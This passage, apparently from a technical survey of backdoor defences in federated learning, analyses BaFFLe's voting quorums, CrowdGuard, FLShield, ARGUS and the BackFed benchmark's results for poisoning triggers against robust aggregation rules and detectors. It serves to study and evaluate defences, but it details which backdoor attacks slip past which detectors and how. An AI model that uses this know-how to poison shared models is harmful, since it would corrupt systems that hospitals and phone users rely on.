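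q ≤ (1 − ρ)(n − n_M).

The malicious validators must also be too few to reject a clean model on their own, so n_M < q. Andreina and colleagues combine these two requirements when they estimate how many malicious clients BaFFLe tolerates, which gives

n_M < n(1 − ρ)/(2 − ρ).

In the worst cases of BaFFLe's adaptive test, five of the ten validators judged wrongly. With ρ = 0.5, the formula allows at most three malicious validators out of ten.

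However, this leaves out honest validators who wrongly reject a clean model. Their votes add to the malicious ones, so the quorum has to satisfy n_M + ρ(n − n_M) < q, and the limit becomes

n_M < n(1 − 2ρ)/(2 − 2ρ).

| Share of honest validators who judge wrongly (ρ) | Malicious validators among ten, looser condition | Malicious validators among ten, stricter condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fewer than 5 | fewer than 5 |
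| 0.2 | fewer than 4.44 | fewer than 3.75 |
| 0.4 | fewer than 3.75 | fewer than 1.67 |
| 0.5 | fewer than 3.33 | none |

At ρ = 0.5, no quorum works even if every validator is honest, because either a clean or a poisoned model could receive five votes to reject.

The experiments suggest that honest validators misjudge clean models less often than poisoned ones. If so, the stricter condition is too pessimistic. Suppose half of the honest validators miss a carefully poisoned model but only a fifth reject a clean one. With two malicious validators and eight honest ones, a poisoned model gets 4 votes to reject on average, and a clean one gets 2 + 1.6 = 3.6. A quorum of 4 narrowly separates the two averages, while the quorum of 5 from the main experiments would let the poisoned model through. With three malicious validators, no quorum works.

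BaFFLe would then tolerate two malicious validators out of ten, but the server can still draw enough malicious validators by chance to change the outcome of a vote. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten validators at random, three or more of the validators are malicious in about 6% of rounds.

Majority-style voting can also miss a backdoor when only a few clients have the data that would reveal it. Suppose two of ten hospitals treat a rare disease and an attacker makes the model misdiagnose some of its forms. The other eight have no patients with the disease, so they see nothing wrong. If only the two hospitals vote to reject and the quorum is 5, the server accepts the model. Lowering the quorum to 2 would protect these hospitals but would also let any two malicious or mistaken validators block a clean model.

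### An attacker who wants rounds to fail

When BaFFLe detects a poisoned model, the server discards the whole round, including the updates of all honest clients. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) object in *FLShield* that an attacker can turn this into a denial of service by poisoning the model in every round. The attacker does not need to win a vote, because the honest validators will reject the model themselves.

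The number of training rounds lost depends on how often attackers take part. If every malicious client attacks whenever it is sampled and the validators catch every attack, each round that includes an attacker is lost. With ten malicious clients out of 100 and ten sampled per round, that is about 67% of rounds, so training takes three times as many. In rounds of 1,000 phones, a malicious share of 0.1% would lose 63% of rounds, and a share of 0.01% would lose 10%. If ten hospitals take part in every round, a single malicious one stops training completely.

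With secure aggregation, the server cannot tell which client caused the global model to be rejected, but it still knows which clients took part. Ten hospitals could therefore leave out a different member each round until the model passes the test, and would find a lone persistent attacker within ten rounds. This does not work for phones, because the same phone seldom takes part again.

The attack is of little use to somebody who wants to plant a backdoor, since the backdoor never reaches the model, but it would suit a competitor or a vandal. Without any attacker, a false positive rate of 2% to 3% wastes only one round in 35 to 50.

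### Sending 21 old models to every validator

The models in the BaFFLe experiments were about 10 MB each. A history of 21 models therefore adds about 200 MB of traffic per selected client each round, or 2 GB for ten clients. Andreina and colleagues suggest compressing the models, which could reduce this to about 20 MB per client. They did not test whether compression shifts the error rates enough to change the vote.

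Clients that return often can keep the old models and download only the new ones. In the CIFAR-10 setup, each client takes part in about one round in ten, so on average it would need to download about half the history each time. In the FEMNIST setup, ten of 3,550 clients take part in each round, so a client is away for hundreds of rounds and has to download the whole history each time.

For the ten-million-weight model in the earlier comparison of cryptographic defences, the history is 840 MB per client, versus 2.9 GB for a RoFL length proof and 40 GB for Multi-Krum on secret shares with 1,000 clients. The size of the history does not depend on the number of clients.

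The amount of data clients must download depends on the size of the model. With one billion 16-bit parameters, one model takes up 2 GB and the history of 21 models takes up 42 GB. Ten clients would together download 420 GB in each round, or 42 GB after tenfold compression. This is feasible for data centres but not for phones. If clients train only a small part of a large model, the server has to send only that part 21 times. If that part contains 1% of the weights, the history would shrink to 420 MB.

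Testing the models also takes time. Consider a CIFAR-10 client with 500 images that trains for two passes over its data, as in the BaFFLe experiments. Assume that it validates on the same 500 images and that computing gradients takes twice as much work as running the model forwards. Counting one forward run on one image as one unit, the work is:

| Task | Calculation | Units | Compared with training |
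|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 500 · 2 · 3 | 3,000 | 1 |
| Validation, nothing stored | 500 · 22 | 11,000 | 3.7 |
| Validation, results for half the history stored | 500 · 11 | 5,500 | 1.8 |
| Validation, results for all old models stored | 500 · 1 | 500 | 0.17 |

A client that has stored nothing does almost four times as much work for validation as for training. Using fewer images for validation would save work but make the error rates less precise. With 50 car images, one more mistake already raises the error rate for cars by two percentage points.

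To save time, Andreina and colleagues let the clients that are about to train also validate the model they have just received. A client that finds nothing suspicious starts training immediately and sends its vote together with its update. If enough other clients vote to reject the model, that training is wasted.

The history also leaks some information, because a validator can subtract each model from the next to get the combined update of every accepted round the history covers, including rounds the validator took no part in. With ten clients per round, each client's update is hidden among only nine others.

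### A re-test that BaFFLe failed

In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 against a model replacement attack that penalises whatever a detector would flag. They gave BaFFLe a history of 30 clean rounds, starting from round 100 of training. BaFFLe did not stop the attack, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%.

The model had trained for far fewer rounds than in the original tests, where BaFFLe started after 500 rounds at the earliest and after 10,000 in the main experiment. The re-test therefore supports the warning that BaFFLe needs a stable model, but it does not contradict the original results on models trained for longer. In Rieger and colleagues' standard setup, nine of 20 clients were malicious. If they used this share for BaFFLe too, nearly every honest validator would have had to judge correctly for the vote to work.

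Rieger and colleagues also doubt the basic idea of checking only the model's labels, because the attacker tries hardest to keep the labels of ordinary images unchanged. They criticise BaFFLe for discarding whole rounds and for never identifying the malicious clients.

### CrowdGuard tests every client's model

Their own defence, CrowdGuard, lets clients test one another's local models before aggregation:

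1. The server sends every local model to every client in the round.
2. Each client runs the models on its own data and records the outputs of all layers, not just the final label. It measures how far these are from the outputs of the global model, and uses its own local model as an example of a normal distance.
3. Statistical tests show whether some models differ significantly from the rest. If so, the client sorts the models into two groups, removes the smaller one and tests again until nothing stands out.
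4. Each client votes on every model. The server sorts the voters into two groups, ignores the smaller one and adopts the most common set of votes in the larger.

Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker can keep the final labels of ordinary images unchanged but has to alter some of the earlier layers for the backdoor to work. In their tests, CrowdGuard correctly identified every malicious and every honest model, except in the first round of a randomly initialised model, when it accepted everything. It also succeeded when ten clients each held a different CIFAR-10 class and four were malicious. Most detectors that compare updates would struggle here, because every honest client is unusual.

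The clients' data probably overlapped more than it would in practice, which makes it easier for one client to judge another's model. Each client held 2,560 images, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training, so in a test with 100 clients, each image must have appeared in about five clients' data on average.

CrowdGuard also requires both the server and the clients to run its code inside secure hardware, to keep the local models private. Rieger and colleagues leave attacks on that hardware out of their analysis. The secure hardware also slows the clients, which each took an average of 29.5 seconds for 20 models, compared with 18.1 seconds on an ordinary processor and 12.8 seconds with a graphics card.

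Under CrowdGuard, the amount each client downloads grows with the number of clients in the round. At 10 MB per model, each client downloads about 200 MB in a round of 20, the same as under BaFFLe, but 10 GB in a round of 1,000. CrowdGuard is designed mainly for institutions. For larger federations, it proposes letting only some clients validate, such as 50 out of 1,000, which is safe only if the overall share of attackers is well below half.

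For a small group of hospitals with suitable hardware, CrowdGuard avoids BaFFLe's worst weakness, which is that one malicious member can stop the training. The server prevents this by dropping only the suspicious updates, which it can trace to their senders.

### FLShield tests mixtures of updates

FLShield lies between these two designs. Kabir and colleagues reject testing the global model because of the denial-of-service problem, and they reject testing local models because a malicious validator could reconstruct training images from them. Their validators test blends of several updates. In one version, the server makes a blend for each client, with 25% of the weight on that client's update and 75% on other updates that point in a similar direction. In the other, it clusters the updates and averages each cluster.

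Validators report how much each blend changes the loss for each class compared with the previous global model. The server removes reports that look manipulated, averages the rest and ranks the blends by their results on their worst class. It keeps the better half of the blends, then clips and averages the original updates used to make them.

Loss is a finer measure than the error rates BaFFLe uses, because it also rises when a model becomes less certain of a correct label. Kabir and colleagues compared loss with accuracy in an attack that switched the labels of one class. FLShield accepted 26% of the malicious blends when the validators reported accuracy per class, and none when they reported loss per class. The result does not apply directly to BaFFLe, which compares changes over time rather than models within a round, but it suggests that BaFFLe might also do better with loss.

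With 40% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, FLShield reduced the ASR of an edge-case backdoor from 85.7% to 9.2% with clusters and 7.7% with one blend per client. Removing every malicious update by hand gave 8.7%, so FLShield left almost none of the backdoor's effect. Abacha and colleagues still consider its validation sensitive to honest differences between clients, which can make updates look inconsistent with what validators expect.

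The rule of keeping the better half also discards honest updates. In the CIFAR-10 tests under attack, the version with one blend per client discarded every malicious update and about 13% of the honest ones. When nobody attacks, the rule discards half of the honest updates in every round. An honest client whose data come mostly from one class seems especially likely to be excluded, because its training can make the model worse on another class, and FLShield ranks blends by their worst class.

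The next table compares the three designs. For FLShield, it assumes one blend per client, ten validators per blend and an even division of the work.

| | BaFFLe, ℓ = 20 | CrowdGuard | FLShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional models per validator, 20 clients | 21 | 19 | about 10 |
| Additional models per validator, 1,000 clients | 21 | 999 | about 10 |
| What the server discards | the whole round | suspicious updates | updates behind the worse half of the blends |
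| Protection of single updates from the server | secure aggregation | secure hardware | secure two-party computation |

FLShield needs the least traffic per validator, but the server has to compare and mix the individual updates. Doing this under encryption adds the overhead that BaFFLe avoids.

### Validation by neighbours, without a server

In decentralised learning, clients have no server and send their models directly to a few neighbours. Several neighbours therefore already hold the same model and can test it without downloading anything more. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a scheme called ARGUS. Each client searches every model it receives for a small patch of pixels that makes the model assign images to one class. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours whether they found a similar patch, and rejects the model only if enough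 of them did.

Comparing patches helps separate attackers from honest clients with unusual data. A model trained mostly on one class tends to predict that class, so a search often finds a patch that exploits this bias. But the patches neighbours find in an honest model look random and differ from one another, while a real trigger looks much the same to all of them.

On CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, two of them malicious, and a Dirichlet α of 0.25, clients rejected 82% of all updates when each decided alone. The rejection rate fell to 14% when they consulted their neighbours, about the same as for an ideal defence given the attackers' identities. ARGUS reduced the ASR from 78.0% to 6.9%, and its accuracy of 45.6% was close to the ideal defence's 48.4%.

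Biswas and colleagues assume that every client has enough honest neighbours to confirm a suspicion. Clients must also repeat the search for every class and every incoming model, which takes much more computation per model than counting errors. Neighbours receive one another's models unencrypted, so the scheme loses the privacy that BaFFLe preserves. Because the search looks for patches, it does not cover semantic backdoors such as the striped-background cars in the BaFFLe experiments.

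## The BackFed benchmark: many defences under the same conditions

BaFFLe, CrowdGuard, FLShield, FLAME and FLTrust all did well in the papers that proposed them, but those papers used different data, triggers and numbers of attackers. BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, runs many defences under the same conditions. Most failed to stop a backdoor that builds up over many rounds. Several also discarded many honest updates or made the model less accurate when nobody attacked.

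The BackFed figures below come from the first version of the paper, published in July 2025. The machine-learning conference ICLR lists a revised version for 2026, with similar conclusions in its abstract.

### The shared set-up

The tests of defences use two image datasets. On CIFAR-10, 100 clients hold data with a Dirichlet α of 0.5, and the server samples ten of them per round. FEMNIST has 3,550 clients, one for each writer, and 30 take part in each round. For text, Dao and colleagues report only attacks. Each test of a defence has four phases:

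1. Honest clients train a model with FedAvg until it converges. On CIFAR-10 this takes 2,000 rounds and gives an accuracy of 74.0%.
2. They continue under the chosen defence for 15% as many rounds, because a defence changes how the model and the later updates develop.
3. Malicious clients, who make up 10% of all clients, attack for 300 rounds.
4. Honest clients train for another 300 rounds, which shows how long the backdoor lasts.

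In the main tests, a malicious client attacks whenever the server happens to pick it, so about a third of the CIFAR-10 rounds contain no attacker and the others contain 1.5 on average. Each attacker puts the trigger on 20 of every 64 training images. A separate test uses model replacement, with scaled updates in a single round.

The test conditions favour the defences in two ways, because the server can read every update and the attacker does not know which defence it uses. But the attacker share of 10% is at least 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones, although among ten hospitals it would be only one. The server also has no clean data, so the tests leave out FLTrust, which needs such data.

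Dao and colleagues compare five kinds of trigger:

- The fixed trigger is a small patch, 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10.
- The split trigger divides such a patch among the malicious clients. Each trains on one fragment, and the attacker later uses the whole patch.
- The edge-case attack uses rare inputs, as in *Attack of the Tails*.
- In A3FL, one malicious client optimises the patch against the current global model and shares it with the others.
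- In IBA, the attacker trains a second neural network to generate the trigger.

### Robust rules on CIFAR-10

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The last column shows the single-round test with scaled updates and the fixed trigger. FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that resemble one another, on the assumption that cooperating attackers send similar ones.

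| Rule | Fixed | Split | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA | Single round, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 16.2% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 61.6% | 54.0% | 99.4% | 100% | 23.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 42.3% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% | 75.8% |
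| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 23.4% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 0.0% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The trimmed mean and norm clipping almost eliminate the scaled attack, which is easy to recognise by its size. Against the repeated attack with the fixed trigger, the median does no better than FedAvg and the trimmed mean does much worse. Dao and colleagues attribute this to malicious clients training mostly on ordinary images, which makes their updates only subtly different from honest ones. This explains why the two rules don't help, but not why the ASR is 24 points higher with the trimmed mean than with FedAvg.

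The server learning rate η may account for part of this. Dao and colleagues set η to 0.1 in every defence that has this setting, so rules without it may have moved the model by the full step. In a separate test with FedAvg, a higher η made the backdoor build up faster during the attack and fade faster afterwards. The trimmed mean shows the same pattern. Its ASR was higher than FedAvg's during the attack but stayed above 50% for only 20 rounds afterwards, compared with 263 for FedAvg. Dao and colleagues recommend an η between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise between slowing the attack and recovering from it.

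Norm clipping lowered the ASR of the split trigger by 28 points and that of the fixed trigger by nine, but had no effect on the rare-input backdoor, whose ASR on FEMNIST was 93.8% with clipping and 91.6% without. This supports *Attack of the Tails* in the earlier dispute over clipping, though with an attacker share of 10%.

An average over 30 rounds can also make a defence look safer than it is, because an operator deploys the model from a single round. Under robust learning rate, which reverses the updates to disputed weights, the average ASR for the fixed trigger was 11.3%, but it reached 100% in at least one round. The same happened with the other four triggers. Some of these peaks may not be backdoors. Models trained with this rule were very inaccurate, and a model that briefly assigns almost every image to the attacker's target class has an ASR close to 100% whatever the trigger.

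### Krum against repeated and single attacks

Krum has the lowest ASR of all the rules for the fixed and split triggers. On FEMNIST, however, the rare-input backdoor had an ASR of 96.5% under Krum, higher than under FedAvg, while the fixed trigger reached only 0.2%. This fits the earlier finding by Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues that an attacker with rare inputs can get Krum to select its update. Dao and colleagues therefore generalise too far when they call Krum reliable against repeated attacks, based on its results for the fixed and split triggers.

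The single-round scaled attack succeeded against Krum 75.8% of the time on CIFAR-10. According to Dao and colleagues, the scaled updates get low scores because they lie close to each other, though far from the honest ones. This explanation requires many attackers in the same round. Suppose four of ten updates are malicious, identical and very long, and the server assumes f = 3, so each score adds up the distances to the five nearest neighbours. A malicious update has three neighbours at distance zero, but its score also includes the distances to two honest updates far away. An honest update has five honest neighbours, all fairly close, so its score is lower and Krum selects an honest update. With five attackers, each honest update's score includes the distance to at least one malicious update, and Krum selects a malicious one.

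Half of the updates in the round would therefore have to be malicious, but Krum's proof allows at most three out of ten. If that happened, the test shows how Krum behaves outside its guarantee rather than a weakness against scaled updates in general. Krum would have ignored a single scaled update because it would have been far from all the others. On FEMNIST, with 30 clients per round, the scaled attack had an ASR of only 0.6% under Krum.

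An operator could shorten long updates before running Krum, so that attackers gain nothing by scaling up their updates. Dao and colleagues do not report testing this combination. It would not help against IBA, which had an ASR of 100% under each rule alone.

### Detectors that drop the wrong clients

BackFed reports each detector's precision (the share of dropped updates that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious updates that the detector dropped). Both cover only rounds with at least one attacker. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the fixed trigger. RFLBAT is another detector that filters updates before aggregation.

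| Detector | Precision | Recall | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% |
| RFLBAT | 26.3% | 36.2% | 39.0% |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 51.9% |

A server that dropped clients at random would have a precision of about 15%, because an average of 1.5 of the ten updates in an attacked round are malicious. FLAME's precision was lower. Judging by its precision and recall, it dropped nearly half of the honest updates, about four per attacked round, and caught a malicious one only about once in six such rounds. This raised the attackers' share of the remaining updates from 15% to roughly 23%, which may be one reason the ASR was higher than under FedAvg.

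In the main CIFAR-10 test in its own paper, FLAME reduced the ASR to zero. In other tests, its success depended on the malicious clients' learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves their weights. This may explain how both results are possible. At a rate of 0.055, FLAME caught every malicious update and the ASR was 13.0%. At 0.025 it caught 1.6% of them and the ASR was 88.1%, and at 0.01 it caught none and the ASR was 83.0%. A lower rate produces smaller updates, which are harder to tell from honest ones. In these tests, FLAME also wrongly flagged between 34% and 44% of honest updates, whatever the attacker did.

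In BackdoorIndicator, the server teaches the global model an additional task, using images unlike the training data, and then tests each client's model on that task. This requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target label. Its recall in BackFed is also high, but mainly because it dropped nearly every client. It flagged 99.1% of honest updates in rounds without an attacker. An unsuitable threshold or an error in the reimplementation may explain a figure this extreme. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that BackFed's own code may contain errors, and that FLAME is sensitive to the settings of its clustering algorithm.

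FLDetector's results are also odd, because its precision was exactly 40% and its recall exactly 20% for all five triggers. Its decisions apparently did not depend on the trigger. This would happen if it flagged the same five clients in every test, two of them malicious. Without an attacker, FLDetector flagged only 5% of honest clients, and its model was the most accurate of the six. These results seem to conflict with Dao and colleagues' conclusion that FLDetector harms the model by removing too many honest clients.

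The ranking changes completely on FEMNIST. This table shows the recall on both datasets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, fixed | FEMNIST, fixed | FEMNIST, rare inputs | FEMNIST, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 93.7% | 56.7% | 31.4% |
| RFLBAT | 36.2% | 23.5% | 27.5% | 0.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 26.3% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 42.7% | 32.4% | 36.5% |
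| FLDetector | 20.0% | 21.4% | 21.3% | 21.1% |

DeepSight catches about one in ten attackers on CIFAR-10 and more than nine in ten on FEMNIST, with a precision of 58.1%. A likely reason is that the defence looks for clients that mainly change the output weights of one class. At α = 0.5, many honest CIFAR-10 clients hold mostly two or three classes and may do the same. FEMNIST clients differ in handwriting, but most writers presumably contributed many different characters, so a client that concentrates on one label is more unusual.

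Multi-Krum is the best detector on CIFAR-10 but nearly the worst on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset. Dropping clients at random would catch around 10% of attackers on FEMNIST, but Multi-Krum catches only 2.1% of those who use rare inputs and 0.2% of those who use IBA. The malicious updates must therefore lie closer to their neighbours than most honest updates do. An operator who chose Multi-Krum based on the CIFAR-10 results would keep almost all of these attackers when training on handwriting.

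### Why IBA succeeds when most attackers are caught

Against IBA on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 81.8% of the malicious updates, almost the same share as for the fixed trigger, but the ASR was 100% for IBA and 12.2% for the fixed trigger. With an average of one malicious update per round, about 300 arrived during the attack, and Multi-Krum missed 50 to 55 of them in either case. The difference in ASR must therefore come mainly from the trigger.

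IBA optimises its trigger so that the model processes it like natural features of the target class. Dao and colleagues found that the trigger fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had sent a poisoned update. The trigger was already a universal adversarial perturbation, a change to the input that makes a model misclassify many different images even without a backdoor. Poisoned updates that get past a defence then only have to strengthen a mistake the model already makes.

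Even a detector that removed all 300 malicious updates could therefore leave an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 60%. Reporting the ASR of an optimised trigger on a clean model would show how much of the final 100% the defence could have prevented. Dao and colleagues write that precision and recall fall to nearly random levels against A3FL and IBA, but their CIFAR-10 table contradicts this for Multi-Krum.

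A defence against this kind of trigger would have to make the model less sensitive to such patterns as well as filter updates. Dao and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research. They suspect that robust learning rate reduces this sensitivity indirectly, by weakening the link between the target class and its adversarial features. It was the only robust rule that kept IBA's ASR below 100% on CIFAR-10, but the ASR was still 60.8%.

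The Multi-Krum result also depends on information that no operator has, because Dao and colleagues gave the server the number of malicious updates in each round. This also explains why its false positive rate is zero, since the server drops nothing in a round without attackers.

### The cost when nobody attacks

Dao and colleagues measured how much each defence impairs honest training by training models from scratch under it with no attacker present. For detectors, the second column shows how many clients would be wrongly flagged on average in a round of ten honest clients, given the detector's false positive rate.

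| Defence | Honest updates dropped out of ten | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0 | 74.8% |
| FLDetector | 0.5 | 74.1% |
| DeepSight | 2.6 | 73.7% |
| Norm clipping | 0 | 73.3% |
| FLAME | 3.9 | 72.6% |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 0 | 72.5% |
| Trimmed mean | none as a whole | 70.8% |
| RFLBAT | 0.8 | 70.7% |
| Geometric median | none as a whole | 68.9% |
| Krum | 9 | 68.2% |
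| BackdoorIndicator | 9.9 | 61.3% |
| Median | none as a whole | 54.1% |
| Robust learning rate | none as a whole | 27.9% |
| FoolsGold | none as a whole | 10.2% |

Dao and colleagues print these figures under a FEMNIST heading, but the tables don't name the dataset, and some figures fit CIFAR-10 better. FoolsGold's 10.2% is about what guessing would give with CIFAR-10's ten classes, while FEMNIST has 62. FLAME's false positive rate of 39.3% is just below 40%, the most it can reach with ten clients, because it must keep at least six.

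A training run of 2,000 rounds with ten clients each produces 20,000 client updates. FLAME, with a false positive rate of 39.3%, would discard about 7,900 of them, and DeepSight, with a rate of 25.6%, would discard about 5,100. Clients would have used time and battery power to compute these discarded updates.

The number of lost updates is a poor predictor of the loss of accuracy, however. Krum discards nine out of ten updates but produces a more accurate model than the median, which uses every client's update to find the middle values. FLAME loses five times as many updates as RFLBAT, but its model is 1.9 points more accurate. Clients with similar data can replace one another, so dropping some of them does little harm to average accuracy. BackFed does not report accuracy for individual clients or classes, so the loss to a client with a rare class is unknown.

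Small differences in the table may not be caused by the defences. When Multi-Krum is configured for zero attackers, it should average all ten updates, as FedAvg does, but its accuracy is 2.3 points lower. Chance or a difference in settings must explain this gap, and the tables give no range over repeated runs. The accuracies of FLAME, DeepSight and norm clipping are therefore too close to FedAvg's to show that these defences reduce accuracy. The median, robust learning rate and FoolsGold lose far too much accuracy for chance or settings to explain.

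In small rounds, computation time is no obstacle to using robust rules if the server can read the updates. Aggregation took 0.33 seconds with the median, 0.44 with Krum and 0.58 with FoolsGold, compared with 0.35 with FedAvg. The cryptography needed to run these rules on hidden updates is an obstacle. The timings do not cover the detectors. In the abstract of the revised version, Dao and colleagues warn that slow aggregation or lost accuracy limits the use of some defences.

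### Errors in published code

Dao and colleagues reviewed the code that other researchers had released with their attacks and found several errors that made the attacks look stronger.

Most attacks add the trigger after the software has prepared the image for the model, for instance by rescaling its brightness values. A real attacker has to alter the image before that step. The official code for A3FL also let altered pixels take values from −2 to 2 when the valid range was 0 to 1, so the trigger could be darker than black or brighter than white. Correcting this error made the attack much less effective.

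The code for another attack, 3DFed, included a version of DeepSight that calculated the distances between clusters incorrectly. This error severely weakened its detection of malicious updates, so a successful attack on that version is poor evidence against DeepSight itself. The code for Neurotoxin, an attack designed to make backdoors last, used the same data to train and test the backdoor. A model could therefore reach a high ASR partly by memorising those images, so the score doesn't show that the trigger works on new ones.

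The errors that Dao and colleagues list all favour the attacker. But a defence that stops a faulty version of an attack may fail against a correct one, so these errors do not show that published defences are better than they seem. Because of such errors, comparisons between papers can depend on a few lines of code. BackFed removes some of these differences by using the same procedure to add triggers in all attacks, but a mistake in the shared code would affect every result.

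Some attacks may also take too long to be practical. With IBA, malicious clients train their trigger generator until it reaches a certain success rate, while the server waits for their updates. In the revised abstract, Dao and colleagues report that most attacks need so much training time that a server could stop them with a deadline. A deadline adds little overhead and works with secure aggregation, but it also excludes honest owners of slow phones. An attacker who can move the work to a faster computer may still meet the deadline.

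### Choices in the test that decide the result

The choice of test can reverse a finding, as the split trigger shows. In the original paper on this attack, splitting the trigger made the backdoor more effective than giving every attacker the whole patch. Dao and colleagues found the opposite. Under FedAvg on CIFAR-10, the split trigger reached 37.8% and the whole one 58.2%, although both had the same number of pixels. On FEMNIST, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%.

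In the original tests, all the attackers took part in the same rounds, at regular intervals. In BackFed, the server picks clients at random, so one fragment of the split trigger may enter training in one round and another several rounds later. When Dao and colleagues recreated the original schedule, the trigger became more effective and lasted longer.

Attackers who always take part together also send more malicious updates per round than a single attacker would. If four attackers with a quarter of the trigger each do better than one attacker with the whole trigger, the cause may be the split or the three additional attackers. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of distributed backdoors, is devoted to separating these two explanations. A fair comparison has to use the same number of attackers, on the same schedule, for the split trigger and the whole one.

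Another choice is whether malicious clients share their training data. The Neurotoxin attack changes only weights that honest clients seldom alter, so that honest training does not undo the backdoor. In several earlier papers, all attackers had the same dataset. In BackFed, attackers with different datasets selected different weights, some of which honest clients also changed, and the backdoor faded sooner. Non-i.i.d. data can therefore hinder attackers too, although someone who controls all the malicious clients can easily avoid this by copying data between them.

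The choice of dataset can inflate a defence's results just as much. FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after a poisoning attack, did well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small greyscale images that its original paper used, but poorly on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. The level of skew also matters. Krum is 14 points more accurate than the median in BackFed, but Li and colleagues found the median 30 points more accurate than Krum on CIFAR-10 with an α of 0.1.

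In *SoK* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues present FLPoison, an earlier benchmark that covers more than 32 attacks and defences with several training algorithms and levels of skew. They object that researchers usually test defences against either poisoned data or manipulated updates, but not both. BackFed's results illustrate why testing both matters, because the trimmed mean almost eliminates the scaled attack but does nothing against the one that relies on poisoned data. Dao and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for using mainly images that researchers have split artificially between clients. BackFed adds natural splits, but its results for defences also come only from images, and it contains no medical data.

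Researchers also have to decide how honest clients train. *On hyperparameters and backdoor resistance in horizontal federated learning* examines honest clients' learning rate, batch size and number of passes over their data. Many security papers choose these settings ad hoc, which tends to make attacks look stronger and defences weaker. When honest clients used well-tuned settings, backdoors were significantly less effective, whatever settings the malicious clients used.

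This suggests that operators could protect against backdoors with little extra effort by tuning the clients' training settings, which they normally choose anyway. Tuning requires no access to individual updates, so it is compatible with secure aggregation, and it excludes no honest clients. But an operator can tune only for main-task accuracy, and the settings that produce the most accurate model may not be the ones that best resist an attack.
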